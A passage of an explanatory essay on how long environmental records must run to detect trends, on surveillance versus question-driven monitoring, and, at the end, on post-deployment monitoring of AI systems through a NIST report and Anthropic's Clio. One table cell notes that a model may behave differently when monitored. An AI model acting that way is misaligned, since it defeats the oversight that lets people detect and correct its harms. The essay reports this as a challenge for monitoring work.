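With a fixed amount of data, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A biologist who treats every bad year as a decline will miss few real declines but raise many false alarms. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and aim for 80 or 90 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting a real change. White (2019), in *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, calls the values of 5 and 80 per cent "purely historical". These values set the chance of missing a real change at 20 per cent, four times the chance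 of a false alarm, which is an odd choice when the change might be a poison building up in drinking water.

### A formula for the number of years

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the years of monthly readings that an observer needs for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a trend:

n = [(3.3 × s ÷ b) × √((1 + a) ÷ (1 − a))]^(2/3)

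Here n is the number of years and b is the true trend, in per cent a year. The noise, s, is the standard deviation of the monthly readings around the trend, in per cent, after the observer has removed the seasonal cycle. The last term, a, is the correlation between one month's departure from the trend and the next month's. It is 0 if the months are unrelated and close to 1 if another high month nearly always follows a high one.

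Correlation between months lengthens the time needed to detect a trend, because a run of high months near the end of a record looks like a rise. If the correlation between successive months is 0.4, the noise is effectively 1.53 times as large. Twelve such months then provide about as much information about the trend as five independent readings.

The number 3.3 comes from limiting two kinds of error, false alarms and missed trends. The observer fits a straight line to the readings and accepts the trend as real if its slope is more than 2 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance in about 5 per cent of stable series. A true trend of exactly 2 standard errors would be missed half the time. To be detected 90 per cent of the time, the trend has to be 1.28 standard errors larger, and 2 + 1.28 is about 3.3.

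The power of 2/3 comes from how quickly the standard error shrinks as the record grows. A longer record contains more readings and gives the trend more time to move away from its starting point. Together these make the standard error fall in proportion to 1/n^(3/2), so solving for n gives an exponent of 2/3.

An observer rarely knows *a* at the start. For total ozone at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives about 14 years to detect a trend of 0.3 per cent per year. If the observer had estimated *a* from only two years of data, the plausible range would be 9 to 20 years. The formula is also an approximation. *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* (2016) checked a related formula and found it very good for correlations up to 0.6 but off by as much as 17 per cent at 0.8.

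More basically, the formula assumes that each month's value depends only on the month before, which may not be how nature varies. Many animal and plant populations seem to follow 1/f noise, in which slow swings are larger than fast ones, so it is quite possible for them to decline naturally for decades. *The Future Orchid Diversity of Great Britain and Ireland* (2025) compared orchid records with simulated 1/f noise and still found 14 species in the United Kingdom that were clearly declining. In such populations, the formula would probably underestimate how long weaker trends take to show.

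### The ozone loss as an example

Suppose ozone readings at one station have noise of 5 per cent and a month-to-month correlation of 0.4. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Halley.

| True trend | Calculation | Years to detection | Total change by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | (33 × 1.53)^(2/3) | about 14 | 7% |
| 0.1% a year | (165 × 1.53)^(2/3) | about 40 | 4% |
| 3% a year | (5.5 × 1.53)^(2/3) | about 4 | 12% |

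Modellers had expected a worldwide loss of about 0.1 per cent a year. An observer who started measuring at this imaginary station in 1975 would have had to continue until about 2015 to detect it. An average of many stations varies less than a single station, and if its noise were only 1 per cent, the wait would be about 14 years, because the wait depends on the ratio of noise to trend. The actual loss at Halley was much faster, at about 3 per cent a year.

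Four years is too short for Halley, though, because the formula assumes readings from every month and the loss came in spring. *Parametric study of E. coli incidence* (2021), an analysis of bacteria in New Zealand rivers, gives the standard error for any number of readings a year. With one October average a year, 5 per cent noise and no correlation between years, the wait would be about 7 years, or about 11 with 10 per cent noise. The British team published its paper nine years after the decline began.

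Halley's earlier readings made the decline easier to detect. Without a baseline, observers have to estimate the starting level from the same few years that contain the decline. If they know the exact starting level and when the change began, the standard error of the trend is half as large and they can detect it in 37 per cent less time.

### More years or more readings

Doubling the length of a record cuts the standard error of the trend to about 35 per cent of its former size, while doubling the number of readings a year cuts it only to 71 per cent. To match the effect of doubling its record, a water authority would therefore have to take eight times as many samples a year.

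Some New Zealand rivers were improving fast enough to move up a whole quality grade in ten years. According to *Parametric study of E. coli incidence*, detecting this within five years would take weekly samples. Even that calculation counts a trend as detected if it exceeds one standard error, a lax test by which a stable river would appear to be changing about a third of the time.

Extra readings also help only if they add new information. *Incorporating uncertainty in Indigenous sea Country monitoring with Bayesian statistics* (2024) assessed a five-year record of fish on the Kimberley coast of Australia. The programme had a better than even chance of detecting a loss only once more than a tenth of the fish had gone. Using up to four times as many video stations at a site would not have improved that chance. If fish are scarce along a whole stretch of coast one year, extra cameras there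 will record the same scarcity.

### How long animal records need to be

Ecologists took up power calculations for trends largely from *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends* (Gerrodette, 1987), although two whale researchers had derived a similar equation in 1976. Gerrodette linked five quantities, any four of which determine the fifth: the number of surveys, their precision, the rate of change, the chance of a false alarm, and the chance of missing a real change.

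His example was the sea otter in California. Repeated counts from aircraft differed by about 13 per cent. With one flight a year for five years, biologists would have a 72 per cent chance of detecting growth of 10 per cent a year. Two flights a year would raise that chance to 95 per cent. But if the population grew by a total of 30 per cent over the five surveys, one flight a year would give them only a 40 per cent chance of detecting the growth.

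Gerrodette also worked out the effect of flying less often. If the otters increased by 5 per cent a year and biologists made two flights in each survey year, they would need eight annual surveys to detect the trend, or four surveys three years apart. The second plan halves the number of flights, but the wait grows from seven years to nine, and by then the population has risen by 55 per cent instead of 41. That delay could be serious for a species in decline. If the counts are imprecise enough, a steadily shrinking population can reach zero before anyone detects the decline.

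Two statisticians, Link and Hatfield, objected in 1990 that Gerrodette's method overestimates power. Gerrodette replied in *Models for Power of Detecting Trends* (1991) that this did not invalidate his original analysis. The objection matters most when there are few surveys. Five surveys give such a poor estimate of the scatter that a standard test requires a slope of 3.18 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the otter figures for five surveys are probably too optimistic.

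White used real records to estimate how many years of counts are needed to detect a trend. The records covered 822 populations of 477 vertebrate species, with at least 35 years of unbroken counts for each population. He examined every possible shorter stretch of each record and calculated, for each length, the share of stretches with a statistically significant slope. His estimate was the shortest length at which that share reached 80 per cent.

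On average, a population had to be monitored for 15.9 years before a trend could be detected. About 72 per cent of the populations needed at least 10 years and 30.7 per cent needed at least 20. Fish typically needed more than 20. Lifespan and generation length hardly helped to predict the time needed, although White had expected long-lived species to need longer records. The strength of the trend, the variability of the counts and their correlation from year to year together accounted for about three-quarters of the differences in the time needed. He concluded that no single number of years suits every species.

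One of White's results appears to contradict Weatherhead and colleagues, because populations with stronger correlation between years needed fewer years to show a trend. This is probably because a steady trend itself makes neighbouring years alike. His regressions also treated each year as independent, so some slow natural swings would have passed as trends, and 15.9 years may be an underestimate. Most of the populations he sampled were birds (747 of 822), and the stretches he cut from each record overlapped.

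A monitoring programme designed to detect one trend can have much less statistical power to detect another. Menon, Southwell and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially explicit power analysis reveals challenges*, assessed 240 camera sites in south-east Australia, where managers poison foxes to protect two small native mammals, a bandicoot and a potoroo. The programme had more than 80 per cent power to detect a 20 per cent increase in the mammals over ten years at sites where managers had laid bait. Detecting declines at unbaited sites was outside its original aims, and there it had less than 60 per cent power to detect even a 50 per cent decline.

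Part of that contrast arises because the researchers calculated an increase as a share of the sites the animals did not already use. If the animals use 10 per cent of sites, a "20 per cent increase" takes them to 28 per cent, while a "50 per cent decline" takes them to 5 per cent, which is a much smaller change in the number of sites. Still, a rare animal can disappear after only a small drop in the number of sites it uses, so cameras are poorly suited to warn of its loss.

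### The price of watching many things at once

Suppose an agency follows 200 series with no hypothesis about any of them, and none is really changing. If it tests each for a trend at the 5 per cent level, it should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms, about half of them apparent rises and half apparent falls.

Suppose that five of the series are really changing by 0.5 per cent a year, with the noise and correlation of the ozone example. After 14 years, the agency will probably report trends in four or five of them, and in about ten of the 195 stable series. Roughly two in three of the reported trends will be false, and the agency will not be able to tell which from the test results alone.

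A strict correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, here 200, so each series has to pass at the 0.025 per cent level. That requires a slope of 3.66 standard errors instead of 2, and it keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5 per cent. In the formula, 3.66 + 1.28 = 4.94 replaces 3.3, and the wait grows from about 14 years to about 18. An agency that applied the correction but still tested after 14 years would have only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting each real trend.

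The extra wait grows slowly with the number of series. For 2,000 series, the total wait would be about 19 years. For an agency that can wait that long, the main drawback of monitoring so many things is therefore the work of measuring them. But the extra four years may be too long if a chemical is accumulating in people.

A second data set can save some of that time. The agency uses the first to pick out suspicious series and tests only those in the second. If ten of them are false alarms, on average 0.5 will pass a second test at the 5 per cent level. A real trend with a 90 per cent chance of passing each test has an 81 per cent chance of passing both. The two data sets have to be independent, because laboratories that share a faulty reference sample will make the same mistake.

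An agency with only one set of records can divide it in two, and it is usually better to do this by place than by date. Halving the number of sites makes the trend's standard error about 1.4 times as large if the sites vary independently, whereas halving the number of years makes it about 2.8 times as large.

A follow-up study can be quicker still. The researchers who suspected antifouling paint could paint some dogwhelks and compare them with others instead of watching the snails for another decade. Because such an experiment tests one stated hypothesis, it needs no statistical correction for the other 199 series that might have raised a suspicion.

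A collection of monitoring series can be informative even when individual trends are doubtful, if far more of them are changing than chance would produce. *Synthesis of Population Trends Reveals Seascape‐Wide Reorganisation of Biodiversity* (Happe, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,058 population trends from the Wadden Sea, the tidal flats along the Dutch, German and Danish coasts, covering 401 species from microscopic algae to birds. Chance alone should have produced about 150 significant trends, but there were nearly 1,200. By the end of monitoring, 737 populations were falling and 459 were rising.

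The figure of 150 is probably too low. The researchers fitted several kinds of curve to each series, which makes a significant result by chance more likely, and neighbouring sites share the same weather. But these problems would have to increase the false-alarm rate about eightfold to explain all the significant results. Many Wadden Sea populations have almost certainly changed, but a manager still cannot be sure that a particular population has.

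### Errors that more years do not cure

A longer record reduces the effect of random variation. If the readings are biased, it makes observers more confident in a wrong answer.

The choice of sites can bias a trend, as critics of the Krefeld insect study pointed out. Suppose a butterfly lives in 50 of 100 meadows. Every decade it disappears from ten of them and colonises ten others, so the total never changes. A naturalist who surveys only the 50 occupied meadows will find the butterfly in 40 of them after ten years and, allowing for some returns, in about 34 after twenty. The survey shows a fall of about a third in a stable population because it left out the meadows that were empty at the start. More visits to the same meadows would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

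The remedy is to choose sites at random, including some where the species is absent. This can be hard to justify to volunteers, who would not find the species at many of them. Random sites may also make small increases easier to detect. In the Australian study, Menon and colleagues found that adding 40 cameras where the native mammals were already most likely to live reduced the power to detect small increases, because there was little room for an increase at those sites.

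Instruments that drift produce false trends too. If an ozone instrument loses 0.1 per cent of its sensitivity a year and its readings fall at the same rate, an observer will have a 90 per cent chance of "detecting" a decline after 40 years, given the noise in the earlier example. No calculation on those readings alone can separate the drift from a real loss of ozone, so the observer has to compare the instrument regularly with a reliable standard.

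A sudden change of method is easier to correct for if someone recorded its date. At Huancayo in Peru, ozone readings from 1978 to 1992 appeared to fall by about 1.07 Dobson units a year, more than four times the standard error. Weatherhead and colleagues noticed a probable downward jump in November 1982. When they allowed for it in their model, they estimated the jump at about 11 units and the remaining trend at only 0.04 units a year, indistinguishable from zero.

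Allowing for a jump of unknown size makes the trend estimate less precise, because the same data must also be used to estimate the jump. A jump halfway through the record lengthens the wait by more than half, from 14 years to about 22 in the example. Running the old and new instruments side by side restores much of the lost precision. In one ten-year example, a jump at the midpoint made the standard error of the trend 1.8 times as large, but a good comparison between the instruments reduced this to 1.2 times.

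Some records begin after the harm, as Hubbard Brook's rain record did. If a pollutant has already halved a population and the numbers have settled at the lower level, a survey started then will correctly find no trend.

A poor baseline also makes recovery hard to recognise. Leung and Gonzalez (2024), in *Global monitoring for biodiversity*, studied 62 combinations of country and animal group, such as mammals in Panama, that seemed to be declining by more than 1.5 per cent a year. They found that if conservation stopped the average decline at once, researchers could reliably detect the improvement in only 14 of the 62, even by sampling thousands of populations.

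In many cases, power fell towards zero as sampling increased. Perfect new data would show that the population was now stable, but the earlier data were so uncertain that it might have been stable all along, and later surveys cannot reduce that uncertainty. Leung and Gonzalez suggest improving estimates of present trends before conservation begins, or accepting 70 per cent certainty instead of 95. At 70 per cent, about 250 sampled populations would give 80 per cent power in roughly half of the 62 cases.

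### When nobody has stated an effect

Every calculation so far began with a rate of change in a chosen variable. Planners of surveillance programmes also start this way when they decide how many sites to visit. *Six Steps towards a Spatial Design for Large-Scale Pollinator Surveillance Monitoring* (2024) suggests using enough sites to make it likely that a programme will detect, for example, a 5 or 10 per cent fall in the number of pollinator species between two surveys. The planners don't need to know what might cause the fall, but they do have to decide that the number of species is the variable that matters.

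For an unforeseen hazard, planners can reverse the calculation and work out the smallest trend that a record of a given length is likely to detect. With the noise and correlation in the ozone example, 20 years of readings give a 90 per cent chance of detecting any steady trend of at least 0.28 per cent a year, whatever its cause. This applies only to the variable being measured. For example, a laboratory with excellent power to detect trends in DDT could still have had no chance of detecting PFAS.

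Planners also need some idea of the effect to choose the best sites. Weatherhead and colleagues compared American stations that measure ultraviolet light. If ultraviolet light rose by 5 per cent a decade everywhere, the trend would take 16 years to detect in Tucson and 20 in Detroit. But satellite measurements of ozone suggested that it was rising faster in the north. At the rates expected from those measurements, detection would take 26 years in Detroit and 30 in Tucson.

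The same problem arises in choosing a season, as it did with ozone in Antarctica.

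## Is monitoring without a question worth its cost?

A programme designed to detect one expected effect may miss another, which is an argument for measuring many things in many places. Critics of this approach, known as surveillance monitoring, accept that it sometimes leads to discoveries but argue that the same money would do more good if researchers first decided what they wanted to know.

### The case against surveillance

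In *Monitoring for conservation*, Nichols and Williams (2006) based their argument on a 1964 *Science* article by the biophysicist John Platt. Platt thought some sciences advance quickly because their researchers keep designing experiments that can rule out a hypothesis, while researchers in other fields keep measuring without ruling any out.

A series of counts usually rules out few explanations for a change. Suppose a songbird declines for twenty years while farmers drain wet fields, cats multiply and winters get colder. Any of these could explain the decline. A researcher who had suspected drainage from the start could have counted birds in drained and undrained fields and learned much more for the same effort. Nichols and Williams call conclusions drawn from an old series "weak inferences", useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

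Their example of good practice is how North American wildlife agencies have set hunting rules for mallard ducks since 1995. Biologists disagreed about whether hunting adds to natural deaths or mostly kills ducks that would have died anyway. They also disagreed about how strongly crowding reduces breeding. Combining the possible answers gave four models of the population, each with a starting weight of 0.25. Every spring the biologists compare the new count with each model's prediction and adjust the weights. If a count is twice as probable under the two models in which hunting adds to natural deaths as under the other two, the first two weights rise to 0.33 each and the others fall to 0.17. Managers use the new weights to choose the next season's rules, so a single year's count is useful even though it doesn't settle which model is right.

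With surveillance, people usually wait for a statistical test to show a decline, then either act or start looking for the cause. Nichols and Williams object that the test does not show which action would be best. Detecting a decline also takes years, during which the population may become much harder to save. A survey followed by a separate study of causes can easily cost more than one programme designed from the start to compare remedies. Managers need an effective remedy, which they can sometimes find without knowing the cause.

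That last objection is weakest when the hazard is new. Nobody could have proposed banning diclofenac to save the vultures before Oaks's team found the drug in the birds' kidneys. Nichols and Williams were thinking of managers who already have a list of possible actions, such as shorter hunting seasons, and they accept that knowing the cause often helps.

They also suspected that some surveillance is a way of putting off decisions, since calling for more data is easier than working out what to do. But they did not want to abolish existing surveys, and thought baseline surveillance might be justified in regions that ecologists had hardly studied.

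Killer whales off Canada's west coast declined between 1995 and 2001 for reasons that were poorly understood. *Monitoring does not always count* (McDonald Madden, 2010) recommends first researching the threats and possible remedies, and only then deciding whether monitoring would improve management.

### Adaptive monitoring

David Lindenmayer of the Australian National University and Gene Likens, a founder of the Hubbard Brook study, wanted more long-term monitoring, but they wanted it to begin with a good question. In *Adaptive monitoring* (2009), they argued that many programmes had failed because they began without one. Planners had instead drawn up a "laundry list" of things to measure. A list like this easily satisfies everyone on a committee, but it spreads the money so thinly that the programme may measure nothing well.

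Their alternative is a cycle:

1. Ask a question, based on a simple model of how the ecosystem works.
2. Design the sampling to answer it.
3. Collect the data.
4. Analyse them.
5. Interpret the results and revise the question or the methods if necessary.

Suppose a team wants to know whether fertiliser is making a lake greener, and measures phosphorus and algae every week. After five years, phosphorus explains the algae in spring but not in late summer, so the team suspects warm water and starts measuring temperature at several depths. To pay for this, it measures phosphorus only every two weeks, after checking that half the old readings would have shown the same trend. It keeps measuring algae exactly as before, so the main record stays unbroken.

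The cycle also forces someone to look at the data regularly, which helps them notice hazards nobody has foreseen. Shanklin found the ozone decline while working through a backlog of readings.

### The Alberta programme replies

Lindenmayer and Likens gave two examples of programmes that collected data before deciding what questions to ask. The Alberta Biodiversity Monitoring Institute surveys many kinds of plants and animals across the Canadian province, and PPBio runs standardised survey plots in Brazil and Australia.

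Haughland, Hero and colleagues (2010), in *Planning forwards*, replied on behalf of both programmes that they did have a question, namely how biodiversity changes as human activities change. No study of a single site could answer it, because several human pressures act together over hundreds of kilometres. Researchers could combine small studies after the fact or use satellite images of habitat instead of counting species, but both methods have well-known limits. A regular layout with standard methods would provide comparable data for decades, whoever was in charge.

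Farr's (1999) early plan for the Alberta programme gives some support to each side. It listed 12 sources of stress and 19 indicators of biodiversity, which looks like a laundry list. But it also proposed refining the list by cost and by how closely each indicator was related to the stresses, and it included large-scale management experiments as one of four levels of monitoring.

Lindenmayer and Likens were unconvinced, and in a response printed with the letter by Haughland and colleagues, they called both programmes "passive" because the designs included no management treatments to compare. Alberta's sites were spread evenly over the map, but the animals might be responding to logging, fire or insect attack. If companies tend to log forests that have burned, for example, an even spread of sites will include few that are burned but unlogged, making it hard to tell whether fire or logging caused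 a bird's decline. They wrote that passive monitoring could show whether conditions were getting better or worse but would rarely show why.

The Krefeld insect record supports them on this point, since farming and weather changed together around nearly all its sites. But their remedy requires the designer to know which treatments to compare, and nobody planning a wildlife study in 1965 would have known to compare sites with and without PFOS. Finding a hazard that no one suspects depends more on some site happening to be exposed and someone there measuring the right thing.

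### What the discoverers were looking for

If surveillance is the best way to find surprises, it should account for many past discoveries. The table sorts thirteen findings by what people were doing when they made them.

| Finding | What people were doing | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| PCBs in wildlife | Surveying DDT residues | Targeted, by-product |
| Organic fluorine in blood | Studying fluoride | Targeted, by-product |
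| Acid rain in New Hampshire | Working out a forest's nutrient budget | Targeted, by-product |
| Thin eggshells | Surveying peregrines after complaints from pigeon racers | Targeted, by-product |
| Antarctic ozone loss | Continuing readings begun for weather research | Mixed |
| Krefeld insect decline | Comparing reserves and keeping a general record | Mixed |
| Imposex in dogwhelks | Examining snails from the shore | Field study |
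| Vulture collapse | Studying birds of prey in a park | Field study |
| Unknown compound in the Rhine | Screening each day's water for anything new | Surveillance |
| Plasticiser in urine | Testing samples for a journalist | Outside any programme |
| Rising carbon dioxide | Testing whether it was building up | Targeted, expected |
| Unreported CFC-11 emissions | Checking a treaty | Targeted, expected |
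| 6PPD-quinone | Explaining known salmon deaths | Targeted, cause unknown |

Some of these labels are debatable. The ozone readings had a purpose when they began, but by the 1970s they were largely routine. Even so, four of the finds were by-products of targeted work, and only the Rhine case clearly came from a programme set up to notice anything unusual. The harm in that case was never established.

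Nichols and Williams make a similar point with pintail ducks. The survey that agencies use to set hunting rules revealed an unexpected decline in pintails in the late 1970s and 1980s. The example is weaker than it looks, because the formal system of competing models began only in 1995, after the decline. The discovery was also a fairly modest surprise, since the survey was already counting ducks and the decline was in one duck species.

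Lindenmayer, Likens and colleagues (2010), in *Improved probability of detection of ecological “surprises”*, described eight surprises from four long-running, question-driven studies that they led. In the Yukon, for instance, researchers found that squirrels, usually thought of as plant eaters, killed many newborn snowshoe hares. Only the two surprises from Hubbard Brook were environmental harms: acid rain, whose first sample in July 1963 had a pH of 3.7, and a halt in the forest's growth, discovered later. The article doesn't compare these studies with surveillance programmes, so it shows that question-driven work can produce surprises but not that it produces more than surveillance does.

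The table is not enough to settle that either, because it does not show how much monitoring of each kind was done. If targeted programmes were ten times as common, they could have produced more of the discoveries even if each programme was less likely to make one. Specialists disagree about which kind is more common. Nichols and Williams thought that surveillance was the usual approach in conservation, whereas Sparrow and colleagues describe targeted monitoring as the most widely used.

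By-products also depend on some inefficiency. Jensen saw the PCBs only because his detector was less selective than the method later used for PFOS. Nichols and Williams say that targeted programmes can still detect changes outside their hypotheses, but such programmes can lose that ability if a designer removes every measurement the question does not need.

### Confirming what someone else has noticed

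Surveillance has a better record of confirming suspected hazards than of discovering unexpected ones. Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010), in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*, give the example of the Tasmanian devil, a marsupial that suffers from a contagious facial cancer. Tasmanian officials had counted mammals by spotlight along roads since 1975, partly to regulate hunting and track threatened species. When the cancer appeared, biologists used the counts to link it to a fall in the number of devils. A new study would have taken years and required uninfected populations for comparison, which were hard to find.

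White-nose syndrome, a disease of North American bats, has a similar history. Property owners noticed it first, and existing counts again provided the baseline for measuring how far and how fast the bats were declining.

### A model for dividing the budget

Wintle and colleagues also built a model to show when surveillance deserves money. A manager divides a budget between a targeted and a surveillance programme. Either may solve a known management problem, which brings a reward *R*. Either may also detect an unforeseen threat, which arises with probability *f* and causes a loss *C* if both programmes miss it. The expected net benefit is:

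R × [1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)] − f × C × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The targeted programme has a probability q₁ of solving the known problem and p₁ of detecting the unforeseen threat. The surveillance programme's probabilities are q₂ and p₂. All four depend on how much the manager spends on each programme. The first part of the formula is the reward multiplied by the chance that at least one programme solves the known problem, and the second is the expected loss from a threat that both miss.

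If the manager has to put all the money into one programme, surveillance is the better choice when:

p₂ − p₁ > (R ÷ fC) × (q₁ − q₂)

Suppose the targeted programme is 60 percentage points more likely than surveillance to solve the known problem, and the reward for solving it (R) is half the expected loss from the threat (fC). Surveillance should then get the whole budget only if it is at least 30 points more likely than the targeted programme to detect the threat (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). A 40 per cent chance against 10 per cent would be just enough. If the reward were twice the expected loss, surveillance would need a lead of 120 points, which is impossible.

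Splitting a budget between targeted monitoring and surveillance can be better than spending it all on one. Wintle and colleagues imagine a threatened insect with about 200 colonies and $100,000 to spend on monitoring it. Solving the known problem adds 10 colonies (*R*), an undetected disaster destroys 100 (*C*), and the chance of such a disaster is 0.01 (*f*). Targeted monitoring has at most a 0.8 chance of solving the known problem, and surveillance has at most 0.3. Spending everything on targeted monitoring gives an expected gain of 7.0 colonies, compared with 2.05 for surveillance. The best plan puts about 57 per cent into targeted monitoring and the rest into surveillance. If the total budget is below about $70,000, all of it should go to targeted monitoring.

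### Why surveillance gets 43 per cent

This result does not show that looking for the unexpected deserves almost half the money. In the example, surveillance has at most about a 0.05 chance of detecting an unforeseen event, so discovery can add no more than 0.01 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.05 colonies.

Most of the benefit of surveillance comes from providing a second chance to solve the known problem. If both programmes are near their maximum effectiveness, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.86, compared with 0.8 for targeted monitoring alone. The extra 0.06 is worth 0.6 colonies, twelve times as much as discovery.

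Even that benefit depends on the two programmes succeeding or failing independently. If the targeted programme fails because the colonies are hard to find, the surveillance programme will probably fail for the same reason. The manager also has to spend the whole budget on monitoring, although targeted monitoring hardly improves with spending beyond about $60,000. It might be better to spend the remaining $40,000 on creating colonies.

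Discovery becomes more valuable if disasters are larger or more frequent:

| Chance of a disaster (*f*) | Colonies lost (*C*) | Most that discovery can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.05 colonies |
| 0.01 | 200 (all of them) | 0.1 colonies |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 colonies |
| 0.1 | 200 | 1 colony |

Spending the whole budget on surveillance would be justified only if *f* × *C* exceeded 100. Even if all 200 colonies were at stake, the chance of losing them would have to be above 50%.

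The result would be very different for the ozone layer, where the possible loss was so large that even a small chance of detecting it early could justify the cost of a few spectrophotometers. But anyone can use the same reasoning to defend any survey by imagining a large enough disaster.

### Why nobody can fill in the numbers

Wintle and colleagues suggest estimating *f* from the past, for example by counting how often an agency has had to pay for an unbudgeted emergency. They think this could give a figure of the right order of magnitude. But if *f* and *C* could each be ten times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. The length of the monitoring period also matters. A threat with a 1 per cent chance of appearing each year has a 26 per cent chance of appearing within thirty years, but someone has to pay for monitoring throughout.

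The chance of detection is even harder to estimate, because nobody can calculate statistical power for an effect that hasn't been described. For diseases, Wintle and colleagues propose comparing past spending on surveillance with how long new outbreaks went unnoticed. Most environmental hazards have no similar record.

The model also usually overstates the value of discovery, because it assumes that detecting a threat averts the whole loss. Congress did not cap sulphur emissions from power stations until 27 years after acid rain was discovered at Hubbard Brook. If early warning prevents only a fifth of the damage, discovery is worth a fifth as much. The formula also leaves out the cost of false alarms. About ten can be expected from 200 stable series, and if each cost $5,000 to investigate, they would use up half of the insect manager's budget.

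Wintle and colleagues still recommend the model as a checklist because it makes planners state what they expect to gain. They found no case in which anyone had set out this reasoning before paying for a surveillance programme.

### Cases remembered because the harm was real

Famous discoveries are a poor guide to these numbers because people remember them for their outcome. The earlier table would list the same thirteen findings whether they came from 1,000 programmes or 50, but the chance that a programme makes such a find would be 1.3 per cent in the first case and 26 per cent in the second.

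This selection distorts the estimates. Hazards that nobody has noticed are missing from the history, which makes *f* look too small. The best-known disasters tend to be the worst, which makes *C* look too large. People also forget strange readings that revealed no hazard. They still discuss the naturally low ozone that puzzled Dobson mainly because a real loss of ozone followed.

A fairer test would follow every monitoring programme that was running in, say, 1960, and record the discoveries, the wasted investigations and the cost. Neither Nichols and Williams nor Wintle and colleagues report such a test.

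The closest thing in the "Late lessons" reports is a review of 88 alleged false alarms, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. They concluded that only four were genuine regulatory false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and the measures taken against saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease of maize. They classified most of the others as real risks, as questions scientists had not yet resolved, or as alarms that had never led to regulation.

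The review is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it does not show that 95 per cent of alarms are justified. An unresolved case may still prove false, and an alarm that regulators ignored may have been mistaken. People who think regulation is too cautious can also object that the standard of proof favours the regulator, because research on a product often dwindles once it is banned, so evidence that it was harmless may never appear. False alarms can also do damage. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and a small number of them developed a paralysing nerve disease.

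The review also doesn't count alarms that a monitoring programme raises but a second measurement disproves within a month, long before any regulator hears of them. These false alarms are probably far more common than mistaken bans, and usually far cheaper.

### From opposing camps to combined designs

The two sides have since moved closer together. In a 2015 article that Sparrow and colleagues cite, Lindenmayer and others supported a balance between targeted and surveillance monitoring. Sparrow's group wants both, along with satellite mapping, and gives an example of an unplanned use of a broad survey. Australian surveyors collected soil across the country because they expected researchers to want it, and others later used it to map where soil bacteria make compounds of medical interest.

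The question of cost remains open. *How monitoring matters for nature conservation*, a review published in late 2025 by Helmstedt, Holden and colleagues, reports that some institutions spend nearly half their budgets on monitoring. Formal studies have so far found that spending on monitoring rarely does more for conservation than spending the same amount directly on management. But those studies mostly assess whether new data would improve a particular decision, so they leave out discoveries that call for a decision nobody had thought of. The reviewers list fifteen reasons to monitor and say that nobody should do it without an explicit reason. Their rule is much less strict than that of Nichols and Williams, because they accept curiosity as a reason. They call the right level of investment in basic research "essentially unknowable".

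Some ways of staying open to surprises cost little. Wintle and colleagues point out that agencies leave vast amounts of their monitoring data unanalysed, and suggest publishing the data so that others can search them. An agency that already pays for a targeted survey can also keep its samples, or choose an instrument that records more than the survey requires.

*Putting the 'Adaptive' in Adaptive Monitoring*, a recent preprint by Pollock, Braga and colleagues, proposes a way to investigate oddities without disturbing the main record. Researchers keep a fixed, long-term programme running and add short bursts of extra sampling when something unusual happens. For example, if a microphone picks up three bird calls that the software cannot recognise, the system might switch on more microphones and alert a biologist. The preprint's case studies are hypothetical, and it acknowledges that researchers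 have very rarely used adaptive sampling in practice. Someone must still decide in advance what counts as unusual. Because the extra data come from abnormal conditions, simply adding them to the routine readings can outweigh the older record and create a false trend.

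## Watching the effects of AI systems in use

Companies test an AI system before release much as assessors test a new chemical. They name a harm, such as helping someone make a weapon, and check whether the system does it. A chatbot can pass every test and still cause a harm that nobody named. Some effects also depend on millions of people using the system for months, so no laboratory can reproduce them. For example, testing before release can't show whether pupils who grow up with chatbots learn less.

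Post-deployment monitoring means observing an AI system and its effects after people start using it. Ecologists have argued over whether to look for particular harms or to record widely and see what turns up, and people who monitor AI systems face the same choice.

### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the difficulties that specialists report. NIST, the American standards agency, published their work in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The team held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what people had said and written into six kinds of monitoring:

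| Kind | What it checks | A difficulty specialists reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to compare with are often late, costly or unavailable |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little is known about how use changes people's behaviour |
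| Security | Attacks and misuse | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Rules differ between countries and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes "human flourishing" | There are no settled measures of benefit |

Unforeseen harm to a population would belong mainly in the last row. Participants asked how to define an impact at all, and one of the reviewed papers raised the question of how an incident log could capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them. Developers also release some models as files that anyone can download, and nobody can easily track or recall those models afterward.

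Rao and colleagues limited their work to the AI system and the components it interacts with directly. They left out social indicators, broad economic trends and the spread of AI models to keep the task manageable. This is reasonable for a report aimed largely at engineers. But one purpose they give for monitoring is to find unexpected consequences, and many of those would appear only in the areas they left out, just as a survey of PCBs limited to factory sites would have missed the contamination in pike.

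### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, built a tool called Clio to find uses and risks that nobody has anticipated. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the tool works. Anthropic also published a shorter account for general readers, *Clio* (2024), which now carries a note that the company renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

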